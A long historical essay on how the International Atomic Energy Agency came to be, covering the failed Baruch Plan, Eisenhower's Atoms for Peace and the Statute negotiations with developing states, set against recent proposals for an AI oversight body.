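# The Origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency: Decolonisation, Apartheid and the Precedent for an AI Agency

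## What is the International Atomic Energy Agency, and why is it cited in debates about AI?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna. It helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, such as electricity, cancer treatment and farming, and checks that they do not turn it into weapons. US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed such an agency to the United Nations in his "Atoms for Peace" speech on 8 December 1953. According to the IAEA's *History*, 81 nations unanimously approved its founding treaty, the Statute, in October 1956, and it came into force on 29 July 1957.

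In 1956, only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons, and the University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History* notes that diplomats did not yet use the word "nonproliferation". The Suez crisis and the Soviet invasion of Hungary took place that autumn, yet the two superpowers still agreed on a treaty almost as long as the UN Charter.

### Two tasks, and the trouble between them

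Article II of the IAEA Statute gives the agency two tasks. It must seek "to accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its help to further a military purpose.

The second task covered only help that the agency itself provided, or that others provided at its request or under its supervision. The agency could check a state's other nuclear work only if that state, or the parties to an agreement between states, asked it to. A country that built a reactor with its own money and scientists, and asked the agency for nothing, had no duty under the Statute to accept inspections.

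The agency carries out the first task mostly through technical assistance, meaning training, equipment and expertise. Angola, a fairly typical recipient, has a current programme with the agency that runs from 2024 to 2029 and, according to allAfrica's *Southern Africa*, covers radiation protection, agriculture, health, water and energy. Very little of this has anything to do with bombs, but some assistance does, because civilian reactor programmes and weapons programmes need much of the same physics and engineering.

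The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich put this problem at the centre of *Inspectors for Peace* (2022), the first independent book-length history of the agency. In a review, *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich*, Reyes (2024) highlights her points that spreading nuclear knowledge also spreads the ability to make a bomb, and that states that have received atomic assistance are more likely to pursue weapons. The second point is a correlation, and the causation could partly run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors and training. Either way, some of the agency's help goes to states that its inspectors will later have to worry about.

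Reyes also retells a story about two IAEA inspectors who arrived in India on the evening of 17 May 1974. While they slept, the Indian army tested a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert, and one of the inspectors, Dimitri Perricos, found out from the newspapers at his hotel.

Roehrlich argues, in the summary that accompanies the Wilson Center's *Inspectors for Peace*, that combining the two tasks gave the agency its legitimacy. This seems plausible, because most states in 1957 had no bomb and no prospect of one, and an agency that only inspected would have offered them only inspections. Reyes, who is more critical, grants that the agency survived but thinks the great powers designed it to preserve their own position and never to hold them to account.

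### From ore to fuel, or to a bomb

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. A mill near the mine crushes the ore and extracts the uranium as a concentrate called "yellowcake". A chemical plant then converts the concentrate into a gas, and an enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need roughly 3 to 5 per cent, while a typical uranium weapon needs about 90 per cent. The same kind of plant can produce both, and enriching uranium to reactor level takes more than half the work of reaching weapons grade.

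A second route uses plutonium. In a running reactor, some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate chemically from the used fuel. The plutonium can then go into new fuel or a bomb. Some reactors run on natural uranium, so a state that takes this route can skip enrichment.

Safeguards are the agency's way of watching these steps, and at bottom they are an audit. The state records how much nuclear material it has and where it is, the operators keep their books, and inspectors compare the books with what they find in the plant. Article XII of the IAEA Statute lists the agency's rights wherever safeguards apply:

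- to examine the design of reactors and other facilities before approving them
- to demand operating records and progress reports
- to approve the method that a state uses to reprocess its fuel
- to send inspectors with "access at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for the material

The same article lets the agency require a state to deposit surplus plutonium with it, to prevent stockpiling, but little came of this. The University of Vienna project lists custody of nuclear material among the roles that the negotiators discussed but the agency received only in part or not at all.

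For its first decade the agency was mainly a scientific and technical body. Its role changed when the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970. Under the treaty, every member state without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, including material the agency had not supplied. Diplomats negotiated the treaty in Geneva without the agency's involvement, although the agency would have to police it.

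The Statute separates "source material" (natural or depleted uranium and thorium, including ore concentrate) from "special fissionable material" (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium). Under the standard safeguards agreement for NPT members, full accounting starts only when uranium is pure enough to enrich or to make into fuel, so it excludes mines and ore mills. A state has to report exports and imports of concentrate for nuclear use, but inspectors do not audit the concentrate as they would enriched uranium or plutonium. South Africa sold uranium for years before it enriched any, which put much of its early nuclear business at this lightly monitored stage.

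### Who runs the agency

The General Conference, one of the agency's three organs, meets once a year, and each member state has one vote. It elects part of the Board of Governors, admits new members that the Board has recommended, and approves the budget or sends it back. It can discuss anything within the scope of the Statute, but on most matters it can only make recommendations.

The Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, governs the agency. It approves safeguards agreements and judges whether states have kept to them. It meets five times a year, according to ABC 17 News. Some seats go to the states most advanced in atomic technology, and the Conference fills the rest by election. No state has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget needs two-thirds. A Board seat gives a state much more influence than a Conference vote, so states have fought over the seats.

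The third organ is the Secretariat, a staff of about 2,500 that includes the inspectors. The Board appoints the Director General, who heads the Secretariat, to a four-year term with the Conference's approval. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, has held the post since December 2019. The Statute forbids him and his staff from taking instructions from any government.

If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct the violation and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The Conference can also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote, if the Board recommends it.

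Reyes writes that the agency has no authority to punish offenders. This is slightly too strong, because the agency can take back what it gave a state and report the state to the Security Council. But its powers go no further, and a state can withstand them if it needs nothing from the agency or has an ally with a veto on the Council. The agency also depends heavily on what governments choose to tell it, and did not learn of the 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl for three days.

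### Its place beside the United Nations

The IAEA has its own treaty, members and budget, so its common label, "the UN's nuclear watchdog", is a little misleading. A separate agreement links it to the UN. It reports every year to the General Assembly, and to the Security Council when a matter concerns international peace and security. In October 2025, for example, Grossi presented the annual report to the Assembly and spoke about inspections in Iran (Global Issues, *UN nuclear watchdog highlights Iran, Syria and Ukraine as key global tests*, 2025).

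The IAEA and the UN do not have the same members either. The Holy See, which is not a UN member, joined the IAEA in 1957, according to the agency's *List of Member States*. North Korea belongs to the UN but not to the IAEA, according to *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a profile by the American non-profit NTI.

The agency had 181 member states in December 2025. On 14 September 2026 the General Conference approved Timor-Leste's application, and several outlets counted it as the 182nd member, including the Portuguese broadcaster RTP in *Timor-Leste adere à Convenção sobre Munições de Fragmentação*. Strictly, the count stays at 181 until Timor-Leste deposits its formal acceptance of the Statute, a remaining step reported in 华声在线's *国际原子能机构批准东帝汶入会申请* (2026).

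More states have safeguards agreements than belong to the IAEA, because a state can join the NPT without joining the agency. The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. But for 2024 it drew conclusions about only 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other 15 had an older version of a simplified arrangement for states with little nuclear material, and the agency no longer considers that version sufficient for a conclusion.

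### The new majority

The other background to the agency's history is decolonisation, the process by which Europe's colonies became independent states. UN membership gives a rough measure of its speed. The United Nations lists 51 founding members in 1945, only four of them African: Egypt, Ethiopia, Liberia and the Union of South Africa. Thirty-five more states joined in the first half of the 1960s, most of them newly independent African countries, according to EBSCO's *United Nations Admits Many New Members*. By 1975 the UN had 144 members.

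As a result, the United States and its allies lost their clear majority in the UN General Assembly, and African and Asian states came to hold more than half of the seats, according to Infoplease's *United Nations*. The IAEA's General Conference also gives each state one vote, so newly independent states could gain influence there simply by joining. Joining did not by itself give them influence on the Board, because its membership did not grow automatically with the Conference's.

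Many of the new states were particularly opposed to South Africa, whose government enforced apartheid from 1948 until the early 1990s. Apartheid was a system of laws that classified people by race, segregated them and reserved political power for the white minority. South Africa was also a founding member of the IAEA and a major uranium producer.

Two groups helped poorer states act together. The Non-Aligned Movement, founded in Belgrade in 1961, brought together governments that did not want to join either Cold War bloc. The Group of 77, named after its 77 original members, formed at a UN trade conference in 1964 so that developing states could bargain jointly over economic questions.

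Their suspicion of the agency predated both groups. According to the University of Vienna project, developing states feared while diplomats were still negotiating the Statute that safeguards would split the world into atomic "haves" and "have-nots". The fear was reasonable, because safeguards attached to assistance fall most heavily on the states that need it, while a state that already has its own bombs and reactors can largely avoid them.

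### Why AI comes into it

People who want international control of AI cite the IAEA as a working example of an idea that otherwise sounds utopian. Rival powers set it up in the middle of the Cold War, and governments now let its inspectors into sensitive sites. It also offers states benefits along with the restrictions, which makes it more acceptable to countries that do not lead in the technology. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, drew the comparison in September 2026, when he and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, proposed an international institution for the most capable AI models, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) lists South Africa among the endorsers. The United States and China are not among the 22 signatories,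 according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026), whereas the United States and the Soviet Union both backed the IAEA from the start. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had opposed global control of AI that July, in an interview reported in RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026). Much of the agency's appeal comes from how it works today, after the Non-Proliferation Treaty and decades of argument. The agency of 1957 was a bargain between superpowers, uranium producers and developing states that wanted different things from it, and the terms of that bargain decided whom it could inspect, whom it helped and who sat on its Board. The question is what those political origins imply for anyone who wants to copy it.

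## Why did the plan to control all atomic energy fail, and what replaced it?

The first American plan for an international atomic agency, in 1946, went much further than the IAEA. It would have put the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry in every country, including the United States, under a single international owner or manager. The Soviet Union would not accept it. When Eisenhower tried again in 1953, he asked for much less, partly to avoid another Soviet rejection.

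### Why the experts wanted ownership

In January 1946, the UN General Assembly's first resolution created an Atomic Energy Commission to find a way to abolish atomic weapons and keep atomic energy peaceful. Only the United States had the bomb, and American officials expected the other members to wait for an American plan. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee in charge of the plan and gave the drafting to five consultants, who finished in under eight weeks. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams. The others were Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the design of the bomb, and senior executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell Telephone.

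*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, concluded that it would not be safe to let each country run its own nuclear industry and rely on inspectors to check it. Acheson's committee agreed, writing in its covering letter that an agency with "merely police-like powers" offered little hope of security.

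Since the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, an inspector has to work out what its owner intends. The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or run every activity leading to fissile material (roughly what the IAEA Statute later called special fissionable material), except reactors too small or too limited to be dangerous. It would license and inspect everything else. Any country that built its own enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules, and nobody would need to prove its motive.

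The consultants also wanted to spread the authority's plants and stockpiles around the world, so that no country could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil. A government could still send in troops, but other countries would see it happen and have time to respond.

None of this could happen at once, so the United States would give up its secrets gradually. Acheson's committee sketched four stages:

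1. During the UN debates, it would release enough science for delegates to judge whether the plan could work.
2. Once governments had set up the authority, it would hand over most of the remaining science.
3. When the authority was ready to run production plants, it would supply the industrial know-how.
4. It would explain how to build the bomb only at the end, when the authority took over research on explosives.

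The committee estimated that the first release might save a well-equipped country up to a year on a five-year bomb programme.

Physical control would start with raw materials. The authority had to know where the world's uranium was before it could control anything made from it, so it would have to send surveyors into every country. The plan also required the United States to stop making bombs at some point, but the committee left the date to the American government. The consultants' chapter on the transition, in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reassured American readers that the existing plants would stay in the United States throughout, so the country would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down midway. Soviet officials could read this too, because the State Department published the report.

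### Bombs last or bombs first

President Truman would not give up American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. He chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to earlier presidents, to present the American plan, and Baruch did so at the UN on 14 June 1946.

Baruch kept the international authority and added punishment. His speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), lists offences including possessing a bomb, separating bomb material without permission and seizing one of the authority's plants. He wanted governments to fix the penalties in advance, with no country able to use its Security Council veto to escape them.

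He opposed the veto because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and a long debate in the Council could use up most of the warning time. This argument is reasonable for small countries. But seriously punishing the United States or the Soviet Union would probably have meant a war, and abolishing the veto would not have made other countries more willing to fight one. UN delegates were already privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

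Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied five days later with a draft treaty. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from the time, the treaty's members would outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violations. Controls would be organised afterwards.

The Soviet proposal would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The United States was also sending its wartime army home while Soviet troops remained in Europe. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, gives this as a reason Washington would not surrender its deterrent first.

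The American plan required the Soviet Union to let foreigners survey its uranium and take over its plants while the United States still had bombs. Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs once "an adequate system for control" was working, but he did not say who would decide whether it was adequate. The Soviet Union could also expect the West to outvote it in an authority without a veto.

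In February 1947, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947), Gromyko argued that the American plan served to preserve a monopoly and indefinitely postponed a ban on atomic weapons. He wanted governments to agree on the ban first and keep working out the controls in the meantime, and he pointed out that they had already banned the use of poison gas without waiting for controls. The comparison was weak, because a country can hide a few atomic bombs but uses gas in a war more or less openly.

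In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Foreign Minister Molotov that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. A few weeks later Molotov suggested adding permanent international control and special inspection bodies to the Soviet proposals, and Stalin agreed.

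In June 1947, the Soviet Union went further and proposed regular reporting and inspection of national nuclear programmes. David Fischer, who helped negotiate the IAEA's Statute and then worked for the agency until 1981, compares this in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* to the system that states accepted twenty years later in the NPT. The large difference, he writes, is that it would have covered the United States and the Soviet Union too. The Americans and their allies found the controls inadequate. This was consistent with the view of Lilienthal's consultants, who had rejected leaving nuclear industries in national hands and sending inspectors to check them, which is roughly how the IAEA works today.

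### Could a better timetable have saved it?

Stalin probably would not have given up the bomb for the plan. He had started a crash programme to build one in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his weapons either. Gromyko was speaking with hindsight, but his account fits what Stalin was doing at the time.

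Congress also acted without waiting for the UN, passing the McMahon Act at the end of July 1946. The act forbade exchanging information on the industrial use of atomic energy with other countries until effective international safeguards existed. The gradual disclosures Baruch proposed would have needed further legislation, which that Congress seems unlikely to have passed quickly.

At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had failed. The commission continued until 1949 and held about 200 sessions in all, by Fischer's count.

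In the meantime the United States relied on secrecy and on buying up uranium. Together with Britain and Canada, it bought almost all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc, first from the Belgian Congo and later also from South Africa and Australia. This made uranium producers politically important, and they remained so during the negotiations over the IAEA. The policy did not preserve the American monopoly for long. Lilienthal's consultants had expected the American lead to change profoundly within five to twenty years, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, was among those who thought the Soviet Union might need twenty. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, about three and a half years after the consultants wrote, and Britain tested its own in 1952.

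### A bank for bomb material

When Eisenhower took office in January 1953, his officials no longer believed that nuclear disarmament could be verified. Both superpowers had been producing fissile material for years, and no inspector could be sure of finding a hidden stock. American companies were also starting to worry about losing reactor sales to the British and Canadians.

The "Atoms for Peace" speech began as a warning. A panel under Oppenheimer had advised the government to tell the public frankly about the arms race, including that the Soviet Union might soon be able to destroy 100 key industrial targets in the United States. Eisenhower asked his speech writer, C.D. Jackson, to draft the speech, and the first drafts described little except catastrophe. Eisenhower seems to have thought of the more hopeful part in September 1953. Roehrlich, in an article for the IAEA, writes that the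 proposal for an agency came late in the drafting and was the president's own initiative.

Eisenhower proposed that the governments "principally involved" each hand over some of their natural uranium and fissile material to an international agency. The agency would guard this stock and distribute it for peaceful purposes, above all to generate electricity in countries that were short of it. As the stock grew, the military stockpiles would shrink, until neither superpower had enough to destroy the other in a surprise attack. Eisenhower expected this to be very slow. In his gloomier moments he thought the United States might have to keep up its military strength for forty years.

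Equal contributions to the bank would have taken a much larger share of the Soviet arsenal than of the American one. Fischer puts the American arsenal at 1,200 warheads in 1952 and the Soviet arsenal at 50. If each side had given up the material for 25 warheads, the United States would have lost about 2 per cent of its arsenal and the Soviet Union half. The bank would have made the Soviet Union safer only if the Americans had contributed many times more than the Soviets, and Eisenhower left the ratio to later talks.

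The proposal also left out most of what the two sides had argued about in 1946, including a ban on atomic weapons and inspection of military plants. Eisenhower presented the lack of inspection as an advantage, because his plan could start "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" of a worldwide control system. He was right, but the lack of inspection was also the plan's main weakness as disarmament. The agency was supposed to check a freeze on new production later, but until then either country could contribute a few kilograms to the bank and make far more at home.

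The United States eventually pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and promised to match whatever other countries gave. The Soviet Union pledged 50 kilograms and Britain 20. Even the American pledge was a smaller sacrifice than it looks, since people assumed that most of the uranium would be enriched to far below weapons grade. By 1960 the United States had 18,700 warheads and the Soviet Union had 1,700.

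### Moscow comes round

The Soviet Union first repeated its 1946 argument that both sides should renounce atomic weapons completely and at once, and it would not discuss an agency until they had. On 19 March 1954, the US State Department gave the Soviet ambassador an outline of a statute for the agency, and sent five similar memoranda over the following months. These documents already contained much of what the Soviet Union would approve in 1956.

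Molotov also objected on technical grounds, telling John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, that the scheme would spread weapon-grade material around the world. A reactor produces plutonium whatever its purpose. Dulles doubted the claim, and his adviser Gerard Smith had to explain that Molotov was better informed. When the Soviets later asked how the United States proposed to prevent this spread, Smith and his colleagues could say only that "ways could be found".

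On 1 May 1954, the United States told the Soviet Union that it would set up the agency with or without Soviet participation. This changed the agency's purpose, because there was little point in a bank that held only American and perhaps some British material and did nothing about the Soviet stockpile. In November the American ambassador to the UN, Henry Cabot Lodge, suggested that the agency might instead be a "clearing-house" that matched requests for nuclear material with suppliers but held none itself.

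Moscow gave way in stages. The General Assembly endorsed the agency unanimously on 4 December 1954, and on 18 July 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to join the negotiations on the Statute and offered its 50 kilograms. It had not obtained the ban on weapons, and from then on it negotiated only about the agency. In response, the Americans partly revived the idea of a bank, which is why the Statute has several articles on storing and guarding nuclear material, though the agency has hardly used them.

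### What each side was after

Historians disagree about whether Atoms for Peace was meant as disarmament. Fischer thinks it was, at least in Eisenhower's mind, and quotes him telling the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission that his chief concern was "to find some new approach to the disarming of atomic energy". Others have dismissed it as propaganda.

Drogan (2011), in *Atoms for Peace, US foreign policy and the globalization of nuclear technology*, rejects both readings. She studied the agreements the United States signed with individual countries between 1953 and 1960, and argues that they served several ordinary foreign policy aims at once. They made nuclear technology less frightening, which quietened criticism of the American weapons programme. They also helped American companies, supported development abroad and tied allies more closely to Washington.

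I think some of this disagreement comes from looking at different things. Fischer mostly describes where the speech came from, and the bank does look like an idea about arms control, though a badly worked-out one. Drogan describes what the government did over the next seven years, and by then very little of the bank was left. A president serious about shrinking stockpiles would also have had to slow down production, and Eisenhower's government sped it up. In 1953 and 1954, Dulles announced that the United States would answer even a non-nuclear attack on its allies with nuclear weapons.

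The historian David Holloway, in *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, finds that Moscow saw the agency as a chance for political influence and scientific collaboration, and did not want the United States to dominate the peaceful uses of atomic energy around the world. The concern about American dominance probably became more pressing once the Americans said they would go ahead without the Soviet Union, because a Soviet boycott would then have left them in charge. The scientific motive is also believable, because when Soviet scientists came to a large UN conference on atomic energy in Geneva in August 1955, it was the first scientific meeting abroad they had been able to attend since the war.

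### The deals that went around the agency

While diplomats discussed an agency that would supply nuclear material, the United States started supplying it directly. Congress made this possible by rewriting the McMahon Act in 1954. Turkey signed the first agreement under the new law in May 1955, more than two years before the IAEA existed, and by the end of 1959 the United States had agreements with 42 countries. The Soviet Union made similar agreements with friendly countries, and had 26 by 1968.

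The United States and the Soviet Union were competing for allies and used research reactors as gifts to win them. Senator John Pastore warned that if the Soviet Union was first to bring atomic energy to the "power-starved nations" of Asia, "we shall have lost the battle". Many members of Congress also preferred direct supply because it let them choose who received American material. They did not trust an international agency to keep that material away from the Soviet Union and its allies.

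American officials worried that they were helping other countries towards a bomb. By 1956 they were unsure whether effective safeguards were technically possible. They discussed mixing nuclear material with strong sources of radiation to make it easier to track, and estimated that a single plant would need an enormous number of inspectors. John Hall, who ran international activities at the US Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether the United States should abandon the programme. He decided against it because other suppliers would fill the gap and might care less about where the material ended up. That argument would justify selling almost anything, but I think he was right that other suppliers would have appeared, given what the British, Canadians and Soviets were already building.

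The agreements took away the agency's customers and also limited which reactors it could inspect. A country that bought a reactor directly from the United States had to accept American inspectors, while one that bought from the Soviet Union only had to promise to use the reactor peacefully and return the used fuel. Most of the American agreements provided for the IAEA to take over inspections eventually, but until then the Statute gave the agency no right to visit a reactor that one country had sold directly to another.

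### Four tasks, and none in prospect

In *Looking back*, written thirty years after the agency opened, Fischer listed the four tasks Eisenhower had intended for it: reduce the superpowers' stocks of fissile material, distribute that material for electricity and other peaceful uses, apply safeguards to it, and act as the world's clearing-house for nuclear information. He judged that by 1957 none of these was "in early prospect".

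The plan to draw down stockpiles had failed because neither superpower had decided to reduce its arsenal, and a bank could not force them to. The bank also had too few customers for the material it was meant to distribute. Nuclear electricity was still years away from competing on price, although Eisenhower had told the UN that atomic power was already a proven capability. Uranium, which everyone had expected to be scarce, was in oversupply.

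The agency had not yet written any safeguards rules and had nothing to apply them to. Nuclear material was moving between countries under American inspection or none. From 1958 some of it came under Euratom, the nuclear organisation of six Western European states, which had designed its own safeguards system while the IAEA was still arguing about one.

The information task had largely disappeared at the Geneva conference of 1955. Some 1,500 delegates exchanged more than 1,000 papers, and France published its method for separating plutonium from used fuel, until then a closely guarded secret. Only uranium enrichment and bomb construction stayed classified. The UN ran a second conference in 1958 without the IAEA, although the agency was already open in Vienna.

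## Who wrote the Statute, and what did developing states gain from it?

Eight governments, led by the United States, wrote the first full draft of the IAEA's Statute. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined them in Washington in February 1956, and a conference of 82 states finished the text in New York that October. Most developing states had no direct part in the drafting until the New York conference, when the agency's structure was already settled. They changed a good deal of the wording but gained little control over the agency and no guaranteed money.

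### A draft by the countries with uranium

After deciding in 1954 to go ahead without the Soviet Union, the United States turned first to Britain and Canada. According to the State Department's internal *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956), they agreed to bring in France and the two chief uranium producers, Belgium (which ruled the Congo) and South Africa. Australia and Portugal followed, so that the group included every country outside the Soviet bloc that produced substantial amounts of uranium.

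Late that year, American officials considered adding Brazil and India to the group. Both were members of the committee advising the UN Secretary-General on the coming Geneva conference. The officials could see that the group would look bad at the UN because it had no Latin American member and its closest equivalents to Asian and African representatives were Australia and South Africa. But they thought eight governments were already rather a lot for drafting a treaty, and left the group as it was.

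The American, British and Canadian governments did most of the drafting. Britain supplied a text in December 1954, and the three worked on it together before showing the result to the other five negotiating governments in March 1955. The eight planned to agree on the Statute among themselves, set up the agency and only then invite other countries to join.

On 22 August 1955, the United States sent the draft Statute to all 84 members of the UN and its specialised agencies (bodies such as the World Health Organization). Fischer, who was a South African diplomat at the time, compares the proposed agency to a trading organisation. It would buy and resell nuclear plant and fuel, under a "General Manager" and a board of 16 states. The draft allowed some inspection of the agency's assistance but did not list inspection among the agency's functions. A member's only legal duty would be to pay its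 share of the costs.

The eight agreed that the Board should run the agency, and that the full membership should elect part of the Board and approve the budget. They reasoned that a few states would supply nearly everything the agency had to distribute. This was realistic, but those states were also writing the rules.

### "Haves" and "have-nots"

At the UN General Assembly in 1954, the Burmese delegate regretted that nobody had asked Asia or Latin America to help organise the agency, and the Indian delegate made a similar complaint. A year later, Syria, Liberia, Israel and Indonesia were among the countries calling for a larger role for the "have-nots". The Indonesian delegate warned against repeating the industrial revolution, with its "sharp division" between countries that made goods and countries that sold them raw materials (quoted in Bechhoefer and Stein, *Atoms for Peace*, 1957).

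Indonesia's complaint was about economic development as much as weapons. Many people in the 1950s expected atomic energy to give poor countries a short cut to prosperity. If a few industrial countries controlled the fuel, the technology and the Board, they could decide which poor countries benefited. Several of the complaining states had been colonies less than ten years earlier, and this arrangement would have reminded them of colonial rule.

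In *The Cold War, the developing world, and the creation of the IAEA*, Roehrlich writes that many developing states argued against an agency that would deepen global inequalities, discriminate or institutionalise "atomic colonialism". Indonesia asked for Board seats to reflect geography, with adequate representation for Asia, Africa and Latin America. Developing states also wanted the agency to answer to the General Assembly, where they had votes.

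In response to the criticism, the eight gave up their plan to finish the Statute alone, promised an international conference on the final text and enlarged the drafting group. The Soviet Union had just proposed a wider meeting of experts. According to the State Department's account, the United States sent its own invitations to stop Moscow from taking the initiative.

The group therefore expanded to include the Soviet Union, the other superpower, and Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally and uranium producer. Brazil joined to represent Latin America and India to represent Asia, as the South African delegate Donald Sole recalls in the IAEA's *International Atomic Energy Agency*, a volume of memoirs. South Africa's was still the only African government in the group.

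### Twelve governments in Washington

The twelve held 18 sessions between 27 February and 18 April 1956, with a break of several weeks for private talks about the Board. India had asked for a later start so that everyone could prepare. American officials used the extra time to review the draft for ways to strengthen the agency's authority. They had already concluded that the inspection rules were too vague, and had written a new set that they considered the minimum needed before the United States would give the agency any material.

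Wadsworth (1956), who led the American delegation, reported the results to Dulles in a confidential letter. The agency was now required to run safeguards, and a state had to accept them before it could receive help. The agency could also carry out research and technical services itself, whereas the earlier draft had only let it encourage or arrange them.

Other changes brought the agency closer to an ordinary UN organisation. The General Manager became a Director General, and the Board grew to 23 members. Brazil had pressed from the start of the meetings for a reference to the needs of under-developed areas, and the Statute includes one.

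The agency's relationship with the UN was harder to settle. Western governments, including South Africa's, wanted to keep the agency away from the General Assembly's arguments about colonialism and apartheid. The Soviet Union would have preferred to put the agency under the Security Council, where the Soviets had a veto. As a compromise, the agency would report to both bodies and consider UN recommendations without having to follow them.

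The twelve adopted most provisions unanimously. When they split on something important, they usually voted nine to three, with India joining the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia in the minority. All twelve then voted for the whole text, though India, Australia and the two communist governments recorded formal reservations on particular points.

### Bhabha's objections and the American reply

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who chaired India's Atomic Energy Commission, led the opposition to strict safeguards. He mainly argued that inspection came with aid, so it would bind only the states that needed aid, not the United States or the Soviet Union.

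India said that safeguards on natural uranium would make this division worse. A country that had no uranium deposits and could not buy uranium commercially would have to run its whole civilian industry under inspection. A country with a military programme could move some of its spare uninspected uranium into civilian plants, and so keep its industrial secrets from foreign inspectors. India was willing to accept safeguards on enriched uranium and plutonium, but not on natural uranium.

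Bhabha also objected to safeguards that followed nuclear material from one generation to the next. Plutonium from one reactor can fuel another, which produces more, and under the draft all of it would stay under inspection. A country such as India, which had its own nuclear materials but needed help to start, might accept assistance once and be inspected indefinitely.

Bhabha also thought strict safeguards were partly an illusion, because any nuclear aid, even training, could free a country's own resources for a weapons programme. This is true, but it could justify giving no aid at all just as easily as it could justify less inspection. Bhabha used it to propose that the agency help only countries without a military programme. He counted nuclear explosives and radiological weapons as military, but not nuclear-powered ships. The proposal would have put the burden on countries with bombs, though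 mostly in principle, since the superpowers were not going to apply for help.

The Americans defended the safeguards without really answering the charge of inequality. Wadsworth told Dulles that they were not "unduly onerous", given the danger and the benefits. He also opposed India's suggestion that the agency's right to inspect come from separate agreements with each recipient, because the agency would then have less bargaining power when it negotiated them. These are decent reasons to inspect recipients, but they do not explain why the suppliers should escape inspection. Wadsworth noted that the Statute did not commit the United States or the Soviet Union to accept "any form of inspection".

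The Americans could also bargain with the nuclear material they might give the agency. When an Indian delegate openly challenged them to say how much they would give, they refused. Wadsworth explained that, given India's reservations about safeguards, the United States had to keep its position open until the September conference.

India had a practical interest in the argument too. It planned to use natural uranium in its CIRUS reactor, which later produced the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. The exemption Bhabha asked for would have helped to keep the option of a bomb open, though this does not prove that he wanted one in 1956. He was still right that the Statute would treat states unequally, but exempting natural uranium would have left a large gap in the safeguards because, as the Americans argued, it could be used to make plutonium for a bomb.

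### What changed in New York

The conference opened at UN headquarters on 20 September 1956. Its rules favoured the existing draft, since an amendment needed a two-thirds majority and delegates had little time to propose one. The twelve states that had written the draft mostly defended it together and warned the others not to upset its "delicate" balance.

Even so, Bechhoefer and Stein, who had both advised the American negotiators, write that the conference adopted about half of the amendments it voted on. States with neither nuclear skills nor uranium had proposed the vast majority. But Bertrand Goldschmidt, the chemist who headed the French delegation, says that most amendments failed or their sponsors withdrew them before a vote. Both accounts can be true if enough amendments were withdrawn, but Bechhoefer and Stein's figure probably makes the conference sound more open than it was.

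Indonesia and Pakistan won more authority for the General Conference. Delegates voted 76 to none, with 4 abstentions, to let the Conference discuss anything within the scope of the Statute and make recommendations to the agency's membership. They also voted 63 to 1, with 14 abstentions, to let it decide questions that the Board chose to refer to it.

The original amendment would have allowed the Conference to make recommendations to "members". Britain wanted "membership" instead, so that the Conference could not tell an individual state to do something that conflicted with the Board's arrangements. The Mexican delegate pointed out that this would restrict the Conference's powers. The final text uses "membership", and Bechhoefer and Stein thought it left some doubt about whether the Conference could still address one state.

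A Polish amendment added the exchange and training of scientists to the agency's functions. This helped developing states, because training became a large part of what the agency provided.

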